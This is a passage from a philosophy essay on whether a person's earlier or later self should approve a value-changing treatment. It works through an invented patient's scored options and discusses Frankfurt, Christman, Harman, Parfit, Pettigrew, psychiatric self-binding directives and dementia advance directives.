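Approval also differs from consent. Approval is an attitude, while consent is an act, usually saying or signing something, that gives someone else permission. Ana might secretly hope the doctor will slip the drug into her tea and save her the decision, but she would not have consented. Or she might sign the form because her husband begged her to, while still disapproving of the treatment.

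According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, much contemporary ethics starts from a general right to act on one's own judgement of what one has most reason to do, and derives from it duties not to coerce, manipulate or interfere paternalistically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) adds that any plausible account of basic autonomy, the minimal status that protects people from unchecked paternalism, must grant it to most adults. Ana therefore doesn't have to judge well to have basic autonomy. Suppose the doctor correctly works out that a better-informed Ana would approve, but the actual Ana refuses. He has a reason to tell her what he knows and try to persuade her, but he doesn't have her permission.

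### Ana's case in numbers

Suppose Ana can choose between a mild treatment and a strong one. We give each outcome invented scores from 0 to 1 for how secure the family's finances would be and how calm Ana would be. She would save less after either treatment, so the security score falls.

| Option | Security | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 1 (mild) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Treatment 2 (strong) | 0 | 1 |

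Ana divides ten points of concern between security and calm. She now gives 7 to security and 3 to calm, so going without treatment scores 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.3 = 6.5. The next table gives every score, using the weights she would have in each condition.

| Ana's condition | Weights (security, calm) | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 7, 3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
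| Informed but unmodified | 5, 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| After treatment 1 | 2, 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| After treatment 2 | 0, 10 | 3 | 9 | 10 |

As she is now, Ana refuses both treatments. With better information, she would accept the first and refuse the second. After either treatment, she would approve of the one she had. We can compare scores only within a row. Her score of 8 after treatment 1 doesn't show that she is better off than she was at 6.5, because she would then be using different weights.

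Later approval is very easy to get if the treatment removes the concern it frustrates. Suppose a bungled version of treatment 2 left the family with nothing and raised Ana's calm only from 0.3 to 0.31. With all ten points on calm, she would score the result at 3.1, against 3 for no treatment, and be glad. She would still regret a treatment that used up the savings but left her values and her nerves as they were. Asking her afterwards can therefore reveal that a change failed or had side effects she still minds, but not that it caused a loss she has stopped minding.

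The third row also contains a tie. After treatment 1, Ana would not object to treatment 2, and if she cared even slightly less about security, she would ask for it. A doctor who gets approval for each step from Ana as the previous step left her could therefore bring her to a result she would have refused at the outset, with or without full information.

The informed verdict is sensitive to small changes in the weights. If Ana's informed weight on security is *w*, and her weight on calm is 10 − *w*, the scores are:

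- no treatment: 3 + 0.5*w*
- treatment 1: 9 − 0.5*w*
- treatment 2: 10 − *w*

Treatment 1 beats no treatment when *w* is below 6, and treatment 2 beats no treatment when *w* is below about 4.67. If *w* were 4.5 instead of 5, informed Ana would prefer even treatment 2 to no treatment, by 5.5 to 5.25, though she would still prefer treatment 1 to both. If *w* were 6.5, she would refuse both treatments. Nobody can estimate how much a person would care about something under ideal conditions to within half a point on a ten-point scale, so a confident claim that she would accept one treatment and refuse the other has little support.

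*On the limits of idealized values* raises a similar worry about the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. It argues that this view is ill-suited to supplying a privileged and authoritative standard, especially without strong empirical assumptions. In Ana's case, we would have to assume that every reasonable way of informing her leads to much the same weights. If some ways lead to 4.5 and others to 6.5, the problem is worse than poor measurement, because there is no single informed weight to measure.

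We can also include her attitude toward the process. Suppose informed Ana dislikes having a pill change her values enough to take 1.5 points off any treatment that works that way. Treatment 1 then falls from 6.5 to 5, below the 5.5 for no treatment, so she refuses it. If a year of conversations with a counsellor would produce the same result without the deduction, she would accept the conversations.

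The impartial observer has no row in the table because her verdict doesn't depend only on Ana's weights. Ana's husband and children would bear the fall in security from 0.8 to 0.4, and they would benefit only indirectly from her calm. An observer might oppose treatment 1 for their sake, or might favour it because living with Ana's anxiety is harder on them than having less money would be.

### Which approval each theory would count

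For Firth, whether giving Ana the treatment is right depends only on the impartial observer's reaction. Ana's attitudes could still strongly affect that reaction, since an impartial and well-informed person may well disapprove of changing anyone's values against their will.

The table shows how Ana weighs outcomes, but Lewis would also want to know how she would want to weigh them. She might give security and calm equal weight and still wish she cared more about her family's safety. For Lewis, the approval that matters is a desire to desire the change, or the life it leads to, given the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. That is close to informed prior approval if the dispositions used are those people have before the treatment. But Lewis defines value by what "we" are disposed to desire to desire, so where others share Ana's dispositions, her approval is only one instance of the approval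 that counts.

Before accepting any row, Johnston would ask whether there is substantive reason to give security 7 points, or 5, or 2. The informed row is usually a better guide than the first, because someone who knows how often bad years come is better placed to respond to reasons. If Ana knew this and stayed at 7 only out of stubbornness, her refusal would carry little weight, and her later approval would also need to be based on reasons.

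Railton's theory comes closest to informed prior approval, but it concerns only Ana's own good. On his account, the facts that determine a person's good include her current tastes and her ability to acquire new ones. Ana's capacity to enjoy a calmer life therefore helps determine her good even before she has used it.

Railton also gives a reason to take some later approval seriously. *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton 2003), a collection that reprints "Moral Realism", continues the story of Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk. He drinks some and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up and buys some because it is familiar, and within a few hours his mood is improving. After several such trips, he wants clear liquids when he is ill and has an aversion to milk. Nobody has explained dehydration to him, and his new desire didn't come from reflection. Railton thinks this kind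 of trial and error tends to bring people's wants closer to their interests, though unreliably, and he warns that a culture can also instil wants contrary to those interests.

Lonnie's later approval is good evidence because he felt better first and acquired the new desire as a result. The order may be reversed for Ana, because the treatment directly weakens her concern for security, and part of her later contentment comes from no longer having that concern. Her calmer nights could still be the same kind of evidence as Lonnie's recovery, since she already wants them, but her indifference to the savings could not.

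In another of Railton's examples, a worker promoted from the shop floor to management finds himself less inclined to respond to employees' grievances than he had previously wanted managers to be. Railton mentions this as a case of wants adapting to a person's social role. Before the promotion, the man would probably have called this change selling out, and his satisfaction with his new attitude doesn't show that his earlier judgment was wrong.

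### Letting in the facts and keeping out the treatment

The informed test depends on giving the earlier self information without the effects of the modification. If the doctor informs Ana about calm by giving her the full course of the drug, and she then says yes, he has obtained her approval after the change, even if he calls it informed.

Some information is clearly permitted, such as how often bad years come, what the savings would pay for, and how often the treatment fails. Former patients' reports are harder to classify. They can tell Ana how they spend their evenings and whether they have run into debt. They can also tell her that most of them are glad, but from this she mainly learns what she would be like afterwards. She shouldn't count their gladness in the treatment's favor, because the treatment produced it.

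What she learns by experiencing calm or vividly imagining it is harder to classify. Suppose the figures about bad years lower her weight on security from 7 to 6.2, talking to former patients lowers it to 5.8, and imagining many quiet evenings lowers it to 5. If only the figures count as information, she refuses treatment 1, by 6.1 to 5.9. If the patients' reports count too, she accepts it, by 6.1 to 5.9. If the imagined evenings also count, she accepts it easily, and with a few more of them she might prefer even treatment 2 to doing nothing. So whoever decides what counts as information also determines which treatment she would accept, even if no one disputes the facts.

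A doctor could suggest a trial. Ana takes the drug for a week and decides a month later, when it has worn off but she still remembers being calm. If her weight on security goes back to 7, the drug was responsible for whatever she said in favour of calm during the week. If it settles at 5.5, she may have learned something from the memory, but she may also have acquired a taste for calm, as people can acquire a taste for smoking from their first few cigarettes without learning that smoking is good. A trial can separate the drug's immediate effect from its lasting one, but it can't show whether Ana learned that calm is worth having or merely came to like it.

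For some values, it may be impossible to understand the value without being changed by it. A person who hears why a piece of music is moving, and isn't moved at all, has probably not understood it yet. If the value of a carefree life is like that, Ana can't fully understand it without beginning to care less about security, so any fully informed judge of the change will already have changed somewhat.

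Shemmer sets a useful limit on an informed self's advice. If Ana's informed self can't justify her advice even to someone Ana has good reason to trust, the advice "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". She may still recommend something that reduces Ana's autonomy, provided she can justify the loss.

This gives us a workable rule for doubtful cases. If, after imagining a hundred evenings, Ana's informed self could give reasons that a sensible friend could follow, such as how much less patient her worrying makes her with her children, then the evenings informed her. If she could say only that security no longer seems important, we should treat the change as merely an effect of the evenings. The rule will sometimes exclude a real insight that she can't put into words. That seems acceptable, because the alternative is to let any sufficiently strong experience count as evidence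 in its own favour.

### Frankfurt on endorsing one's desires

We can also ask whether the desires Ana ends up with are her own. Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, or self-government, and Harry Frankfurt's answer has been the most influential. In his terms, a person has a second-order volition when she wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act. According to a Pomona College page on his theory, which quotes his 1971 paper, a person exercises freedom of the will when she brings her will into line with her second-order volitions. The unwilling addict, who acts on a craving against his own wishes, lacks this freedom. So does a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions. Frankfurt later added that the person must endorse the desire wholeheartedly.

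This explains why some people experience a change in their desires as liberating. If Ana saves out of fear and wishes the fear didn't control her, she resembles the unwilling addict, and treatment 1 might give her the will she wants. If she wholeheartedly endorses her caution, the same treatment would take away the will she wants.

But suppose we apply the test only after treatment 2. Ana now acts on her desire for calm, wants to act on it, and has no concern for security left to make her hesitate. She is more wholehearted than she has ever been. Any modification thorough enough to alter both levels of desire will pass the test in this way. Frankfurt did write that someone may feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Ana could feel this about a match her doctor arranged, but the treatment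 may also have removed any inclination to worry about it.

Critics have also asked what "identifying" with a desire means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may mean merely acknowledging that one has the desire, but an addict can do that with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, the condition is too strict, because people don't fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs. *Desires and Beliefs* makes a related objection, that people can recognise that they differ from how they would like to be without treating their shortcomings as alien. If Ana regrets her anxious thrift but thinks it is thoroughly like her, her wish to lose it doesn't show that the treatment would restore her true self.

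A further objection is that second-order attitudes may be no more authentic than the desires they endorse. A manipulator who can give Ana a desire can also give her a wish to have it, and testing that wish by a still higher one starts a regress. Frankfurt tried to stop the regress by saying that a person can identify with a desire decisively, so that no further question arises. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) considers one reading of this, on which there are objectively good reasons to identify with the desire, whatever the person knows or wants. He objects that autonomy would then have little to do with the decisions people actually make.

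Christman also rejects "integration" views, which hold that no level of desire has priority and that a person is autonomous if all her motives and principles fit together. Brainwashing could produce a perfectly coherent set of desires and, if severe enough, a perfectly coherent life. After treatment 2, Ana's motives would fit together very well, because the treatment would have removed the one that caused the conflict.

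### Christman on resisting the process

Christman's own proposal is historical. He points out that hypnosis and subliminal messages don't stop a person from doing what she wants. They make her want something, so we won't find the problem by looking for obstacles to her action. We have to look at how the desire developed. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, describes this historical component as Christman's crucial advance on the theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions, which amount to the following:

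1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman's minimal rationality requires roughly that her beliefs are not obviously inconsistent and her preferences are not circular. It doesn't require full information, so the Ana who attends to the process is much closer to present Ana than to Ana-Plus. With weights of 7 and 3 she would resist both treatments, and if someone gave her treatment 1 in secret, her new values would not be autonomous, even though her informed self would have chosen that treatment. Lonnie's new taste for clear drinks passes the test easily because, although he never noticed it developing, he would hardly have resisted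 it if he had.

Christman contrasts his test with a similar one by Robert Young, on which a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it once she knows how she acquired it. But conditioning can be so strong that she would identify with the desire even then. After treatment 2, Ana could learn from her medical file exactly what the doctor did to her and not mind. On Christman's test, this doesn't settle the matter, because we have to consider how she would have reacted to the treatment while it was taking effect.

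But a treatment that takes effect gradually can change her reaction before it is complete. Suppose the first few doses lower her weight on security from 7 to 5.9. Treatment 1 now scores 6.05 against 5.95 for stopping, so she no longer resists. The drug needn't have inhibited her self-reflection, since she may be thinking as clearly as before, but with different weights. To exclude this case, we would have to ask Ana before the first dose, once she knows what the whole course will do. That makes the test more like informed prior approval, and we again have to inform her about the new values without giving them to her.

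Mele noticed that the third condition requires the person's past reflection on how the desire developed to have been rational, but doesn't require the person to be rational now. Christman told him in correspondence that he wished to require minimal rationality in the present as well, which Mele called "a step in a promising direction". Mele also doubts that a conflicting desire always threatens autonomy. He imagines a sprinter who has learned to ignore shouts from pranksters at the starting line. A shout gives her a brief, weak desire not to run, but she runs anyway, and her desire to run is no less autonomous. Similarly, an occasional pang about the savings after treatment 1 wouldn't prove that Ana's calm was not her own. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, his reply to Mele, Christman (1993) conceded that he had focused too narrowly on desires.

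Attending to a process may also be harder than the test suggests, and may change how a person responds to it. Christman's *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* discusses the worry that accounts like his seem to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, and that reflection can disturb people's moral commitments. A woman who asked herself at each stage of falling in love whether she accepted what was happening might well begin to resist, and the constant self-examination could be the cause. So the fact that she would have resisted on reflection isn't always evidence that something was wrong with how she fell in love.

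Christman thinks no kind of process is incompatible with autonomy in itself. For any process a critic names, he says, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. A smoker who books a session with a hypnotist seems to be a real example, and most people would say that her new distaste for cigarettes is her own. But her wish to be hypnotised must itself be autonomous, so we may have to look into its history too. That inquiry goes back through her past, whereas the regress in Frankfurt's theory goes up through levels of desire. It stops naturally at early childhood, but at that age she was in no position to reflect on anything.

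According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Natalie Stoljar, Paul Benson and Marina Oshana require a stronger condition for autonomy, which is called "substantive independence". On this view, a person whose preferences form under other people's constraint is not autonomous, even if she freely chose to be in that position. Suppose Ana's husband is tired of her thrift, and out of love she lets him decide which values a treatment will give her. The new values could be her own by Christman's test, but these philosophers would deny it. Their condition, however, threatens to reserve autonomy for ways of life that a particular political outlook finds acceptable. Christman's view avoids this because it puts no limits on what an autonomous person may want.

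The lack of limits also means that a bad value can pass the historical test. If the man brought up to despise foreigners attended to his father's lessons as a boy and found nothing in them to resist, his contempt may count as autonomous. If someone later offered him a treatment for it, he would resist, so any respect for foreigners it gave him would not count as autonomous. He would resist the treatment at forty because it conflicts with many of his values, but at six he may have had none that conflicted with his father's lessons. A test of prior approval, informed or not, favours his contempt for the same reason, since it requires him to approve of the treatment in advance but never required him to approve of the upbringing.

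## When the earlier and the later self disagree

Requiring approval before a change would let the man who despises foreigners keep his contempt, but approval afterwards is too easy to get. Ana refuses her treatment today and would be pleased with it next year, so she and her doctor need a way to choose between the two opinions. Philosophers have mostly approached this choice through examples.

### Being glad afterwards

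Derek Parfit imagined an offer to make someone addicted to a drug and supply her with it for life. Every morning she would wake with an extremely strong desire for an injection. The injection would give her no pleasure, and the desire would become painful only if she had to wait more than an hour. She would always have the drug to hand, and her life would otherwise stay the same. Parfit used the example against the view that a life goes better the more desires the person fulfils in it. On that view she should accept, because she would gain and fulfil thousands of strong desires, but most people would refuse. The example also becomes an objection to relying on later approval if we add that the drug would make her glad to be addicted, since her gladness would hardly make the offer better.

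Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when future gladness is a good reason to act. It often seems to be one. For example, she was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, and concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did. The same reasoning would be bad if she were considering a drug that led her to make terrible choices and be happy with them, because her gladness would then be unreasonable. Cases are harder when the later gladness is entirely reasonable.

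One of these concerns a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child. If she has one now, she will love him and be glad that she did. If she waits ten years, she will love a different child and be glad that she waited, so the argument supports both choices. Harman thinks having a child now would be unreasonable, because the girl's life will go much better if she waits and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that. Choosing whichever option would make someone gladder doesn't solve the problem either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love him and be more intensely glad that she had him than she would ever be about prudently deciding not to.

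Harman thinks such arguments rely on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose someone reasonably expects that she will later have a reasonable preference, and that she will then be no worse at knowing the facts or judging values. According to the principle, she should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because in forming them we always aim at the truth, so it makes sense to defer to a later self who knows at least as much as we do now. Preferences are different, in Harman's view, because what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love. The young mother can reasonably prefer that her son exists, even if she admits that her life would have gone better had she waited. Before she conceives, she has no son to love, so the same preference would be unreasonable.

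Harman makes the same argument about parents who must decide whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decline, they will probably love the deaf adult their child becomes and be glad of their decision, but it doesn't follow that they should decline. Harman also claims that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear. Many deaf people would dispute this, but her criticism of the inference doesn't depend on that claim.

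If Harman is right, the earlier and later selves can disagree without either making a mistake. The girl is right to want to wait, and the mother she might become would be right to be glad she didn't. The mother's approval would then not be evidence that the girl should have a child now.

Harman thinks future gladness is still a reason to think a choice is right, but other facts can defeat that reason. The gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from love for a particular person or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime is the closest to Ana's treatment. A recruit who is now rather lazy and likes to challenge authority would come to value toughness and respect for authority, and would be glad to have changed. Harman thinks this doesn't show that the recruit should join, though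 she admits that the mistake in this reasoning is less obvious here. Love can't explain the recruit's gladness, since she need not have come to love anyone. A more likely explanation is that she can no longer identify with the lazy person she used to be, and a calm Ana might have the same difficulty with her anxious self.

### Binding a later self

Parfit's other example seems to favour the earlier self. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who remains as only his corrupted later self. In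 middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the other from it. Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly regard herself as bound even if the older man releases her, because she made her promise to the young man. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares this to a promise his father made to his mother, which Pettigrew can't release his father from. This comes close to treating the two selves as two people, which is a much stronger claim than that one man's values have changed.

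Most readers probably sympathise with the young man, but this may be partly because they think the peasants should have the land. We can test this explanation by swapping the ideals. Suppose a young landowner despises his peasants, fears that age will make him soft, and has his wife promise never to let him give them anything. Thirty years later he has come to respect them and asks her to release him from the promise. Few people would say that she must refuse out of loyalty to the man she married. The original example may therefore show only that we prefer generous selves to selfish ones.

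Pettigrew gives a modern version without the promise or the wife. Fernando can make a binding decision to give 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He wants to do it, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should make the binding decision. The case seems less clear than the Russian's, since wanting to provide for one's children is hardly a corruption.

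It is also unclear how far back the earlier self's authority would go. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician, but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. If her earlier self had authority because it held its ambition sincerely and for a long time, Blandine would have to join a band she does not want to join.

Dale Dorsey gave a more general reason for caution in a 2010 paper about what he called the status-quo bias, people's tendency to prefer what they are likely to get anyway. Ana has long been able to save money but rarely to relax, so she may value security highly partly because she has adapted to that life. But her later self will have adapted to a calm life in the same way. The bias is therefore a reason to distrust both opinions, and to deny that Ana's present values deserve protection just because she already has them.

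Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this kind of bias in 2006. If someone opposes reducing a trait, we ask whether she would favour increasing it. If Ana wants to be neither less careful nor more careful with money, she should be able to explain why her present level is about right. She may have a good explanation, such as the size of her family's debts, but being used to that level isn't a good explanation.

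L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a further problem for prior approval. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they value. Becoming a parent may be one. Paul argues that someone deciding whether to have such an experience can't choose in the usual way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for her, because she doesn't know what one of them would be like. She could instead choose based on whether she wants to find out who she would become. Ana might say yes out of curiosity, or no because her family would suffer for it.

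Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that a woman can imagine pregnancy and parenthood in advance, and that even if she couldn't, she could decide rationally by relying on what others tell her about the value of these experiences. Harman considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist. This is a serious worry given her earlier argument, since their gladness may be reasonable without being evidence that having a child was the best choice. But parents can still be reliable about how much they sleep and what they have given up.

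A related problem arises for nudges, which arrange choices to steer people without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether the people it steered judge it legitimate. As Pettigrew explains in a later paper, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein noticed that this test often goes wrong when the nudge leads to an experience that changes people's values, since they may approve only because of the change.

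### Rules for settling the disagreement

In *Yes, we can! But should we?*, Fekete (2026) explains why neither self can always win. He discusses "neuroscaping", his term for deliberately shaping experience by controlling brain activity. He has a professional interest in the subject, as chief science officer of a company that measures brain activity. In one of his examples, which is close to Ana's case, a person seeks relief from anxiety and then stops valuing the caution that the anxiety used to supply. Fekete says that an absolute veto for the earlier self would rule out transformations that people deliberately seek. This is slightly overstated, because someone who seeks a transformation has presumably approved of it. But a veto could still block a change if the person wants the relief and objects to something that comes with it.

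If the later self's judgement were final, almost any intervention would look successful. Fekete writes that her contentment is "part of the outcome to be judged, not an independent audit of ...". He recommends carrying out the intervention in steps, using the person's responses to revise both its aims and its methods, and keeping disagreements between earlier and later judgements open to reconsideration. He also rules out continuing if the person refuses. This advice is sensible for a slow, reversible treatment, but less useful if each step makes the patient less likely to refuse the next.

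We could instead require both selves to approve, or weigh their opinions together. We can compare these rules using a case from Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) in which every option leads to regret. Whether you marry or stay unmarried, you will prefer the alternative.

The table applies four rules to this case and three earlier ones. In the drug case, we assume the addict will be glad afterwards.

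| Rule | Parfit's drug | Treatment for contempt | The Russian's land | Bykvist's marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self decides | Refuse | Refuse | Give it away | Follow your present preference |
| Later self decides | Accept | Accept | Keep it | No stable answer |
| Both must approve | Refuse | Refuse | No answer | No answer |
| Weigh the selves together | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |

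Requiring both selves to approve is cautious and seems suitable for drastic changes that aren't urgent. But it gives no answer about the land, because one self objects to giving it away and the other objects to keeping it. In the marriage case, staying single fails the test as clearly as marrying does. The rule works only if we treat one option as a default that needs no approval, but that favors whatever the person is already doing and also protects the man's contempt.

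Bykvist proposes that your feelings about a life count only if you have them while leading it. We should therefore compare how much you would like married life as a married person with how much you would like single life as a single person, and ignore any wish you would have, once married, to be single.

An example from Pettigrew makes this more plausible. A cafeteria offers two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and are then served the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and are then served the chocolate. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer chocolate to sorbet. It still seems obvious that you should choose the first, because you will love what you are served, even though you will wish it were chocolate.

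Bykvist's proposal is less attractive when a change makes someone easier to please. If the addict in Parfit's example were delighted with her life, the proposal would seem to favour the addiction unless we had a reason to exclude her delight. Comparing the lives can also be difficult. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that a stable standard of well-being is hard to find when preferences set the standard and those preferences vary. He adds that we risk incoherence if we let a person's preferences settle which of two things is better for her and her desires settle which things are good for her.

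Pettigrew's rule gives some weight to the present self as well. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self makes each decision for all of them, using an average of their values.

If every self had equal weight, this rule would often recommend changing oneself to suit one's circumstances. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She values the conservation job at 6 and the police job at 2, as she did in the past. She knows that police training would make her value conformity more, so that she would come to value the police job at 18. Working as a conservation officer would leave her values unchanged. If her past, present and future selves count equally, the police job scores (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3, and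 the conservation job scores 6. Pettigrew finds such results hard to accept. The rule could also recommend that someone in an oppressive society learn to like the oppression, even if she could have reduced it.

He therefore suggests giving more weight to the present self, and to other selves whose values are close to hers on matters relevant to the decision. Aneri should join the police only if her later self has more than a quarter of the total weight. At exactly a quarter, the police job scores ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 18 = 6, the same as the conservation job. Pettigrew also points out that a later self can't prevail just by wanting something more intensely. If Fernando's retired self cared enormously about keeping all his money, that self's values would be further from Fernando's present ones and would get less weight.

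This rule is more flexible than the others, but it has a weakness that directly affects Ana. It discounts a later self for having different values, even when the new values are better. The man who has learned to respect foreigners is as far from his earlier self as many addicts are from theirs, so the rule discounts his view for the same reason. We could give his view more weight because his new values are better, but then we would be relying on our judgement that they are better rather than on the rule.

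The rule also requires us to compare how strongly different selves value things. If we pretended that Ana's invented scores were comparable, the rule would select the mild treatment whenever her later self had more than 40 per cent of the weight. We can't tell from her case whether that is too much weight to give her later self.

Some subjectivists would object to giving the later self's wishes independent weight. Parfit complained that subjectivism can't explain why reasons we will have in the future should have authority now. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer accepts that future reasons sometimes have this authority, and says subjectivists disagree about how to respond. One group holds that only present desires are fundamental sources of reasons. If this group is right, Ana should consider her later self's wishes only so far as she cares about them today,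 so weighing the two selves together would still leave the decision to the earlier one.

### A patient with two states of mind

Ana can't consult her later self before the treatment, but a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease came unusually close to consulting his. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Leentjens and colleagues describe a 62-year-old man with electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a part of the brain where electrical stimulation can relieve the disease's movement symptoms. Three years after the operation, the stimulation was making him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help.

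When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, he regained his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. They found no setting in between. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and very little movement, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move reasonably well and look after himself. The doctors considered him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and was legally committed there.

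The doctors trusted the unstimulated man because he was competent, not because he came first. He also had an advantage over Ana because he had already lived in both states. His choice doesn't show that he approved of being manic, since he could move only if he accepted the mania. Being bedridden may also have led him to give movement more weight than he would have at other times, although he had a good reason to do so. If he had later demanded to leave the ward, his doctors would have had to decide whether his earlier choice still bound him.

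Felicitas Kraemer later interpreted such a decision in terms of authenticity, or being true to oneself, and Walter Glannon in terms of autonomy. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, finds their disagreement somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer's conclusions rest on the testimony of one patient. The case is also unusual, since *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites an estimate that about 4 per cent of patients develop hypomania, a milder form of mania, when doctors stimulate this part of the brain. The Dutch patient's decision shows that a competent person may prefer a state in which he will lose his competence, but it doesn't settle whether his doctors should have honoured that preference.

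### Asking in advance to be overruled

We have better evidence about what people think of binding a later self. A self-binding directive is a document in which a person with a mental illness asks clinicians to treat her during a future severe episode, even if she refuses at the time. People sometimes call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely.

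In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed an online survey from late 2017. The charity Bipolar UK sent it to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 1,131 patients and carers (5.6 per cent) completed it. After exclusions, the sample contained 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. When asked whether a self-binding statement was a good idea, 719 (77 per cent) said definitely or probably yes, 90 (10 per cent) said definitely or probably no, and most of the rest were neutral.

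The researchers then studied the reasons given by 565 respondents whose written answers were clear enough to use. These respondents were generally well educated, and most were white British women. Sixty-two per cent had been in hospital for their mental health, and 34 per cent had been detained involuntarily. Of the 565, 463 (82 per cent) were in favour, 37 (7 per cent) were ambivalent and 65 (12 per cent) were against.

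Of the 463 supporters, 411 (89 per cent) said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. One explained that she wants to die when she is depressed and doesn't when she is well. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment in time, or greater control over their lives. One person who had already given staff permission to detain her wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

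Of the 65 opponents, 33 had practical worries, for example that a directive might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Twenty-six said their thinking when ill could still be valid, and 26 thought a directive could harm their rights or dignity. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed a right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic and said it helped him move his life on in important ways, but he didn't expect a psychiatrist to believe him.

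These results are good evidence that many people with bipolar disorder want such directives, but the percentages may not hold for patients in general. Nearly 95 per cent of the mailing list didn't complete the survey, and people who distrust psychiatry may be less likely to join such a list. The question began, "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which might have encouraged agreement. It was also about respecting an advance care plan, with no mention of compulsory treatment. Someone could use a plan to ask clinicians to keep them out of hospital, and one opponent objected to directives for that reason.

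The survey can't establish that the earlier self has authority over the later one. Most respondents were presumably fairly well when they answered, so their answers mainly reflect the earlier self's opinion, which is one of the two in dispute. A survey of people during manic episodes might give a different result, but it would be no more decisive.

The supporters' reasons are more helpful than their numbers. Most of them argued that illness damages their ability to decide, not that their earlier wishes should win because they were earlier or more truly their own. After an episode, they can also look back with their usual values and say whether they are grateful. Neither point applies to Ana, because her treatment would change what she cares about without making her reason badly, and she would have no later recovery from which to judge it.

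Researchers also disagree about the ethics of these directives. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 articles and finds that supporters appeal to patients' autonomy, which some of the opponents in the survey also wanted to protect. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) examines patients who ask for compulsory admission because they don't trust their own suicidal impulses. One argument for granting the request is that doing so defends the patient's authentic self. Lundahl and colleagues conclude that compulsory care is not justified when there is significant uncertainty about whether it would help, or uncertainty about the patient's capacity to decide.

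### Advance directives in dementia

People usually recover from a bipolar episode, but they do not recover from dementia, so their earlier values may never return. Ronald Dworkin discussed this problem in *Life's Dominion* (1993) through the case of a real patient called Margo. She had Alzheimer's disease and could not follow the books she read, but she enjoyed her days, and a medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if a woman like Margo developed pneumonia and had earlier, while still competent, signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she got Alzheimer's.

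Dworkin thought they should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or food, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a success. Margo still has experiential interests, but he believed she can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole. Her earlier self could, and she thought years of dementia would spoil it. On this view, the earlier self has authority because only she ever judged what would make her life as a whole a success.

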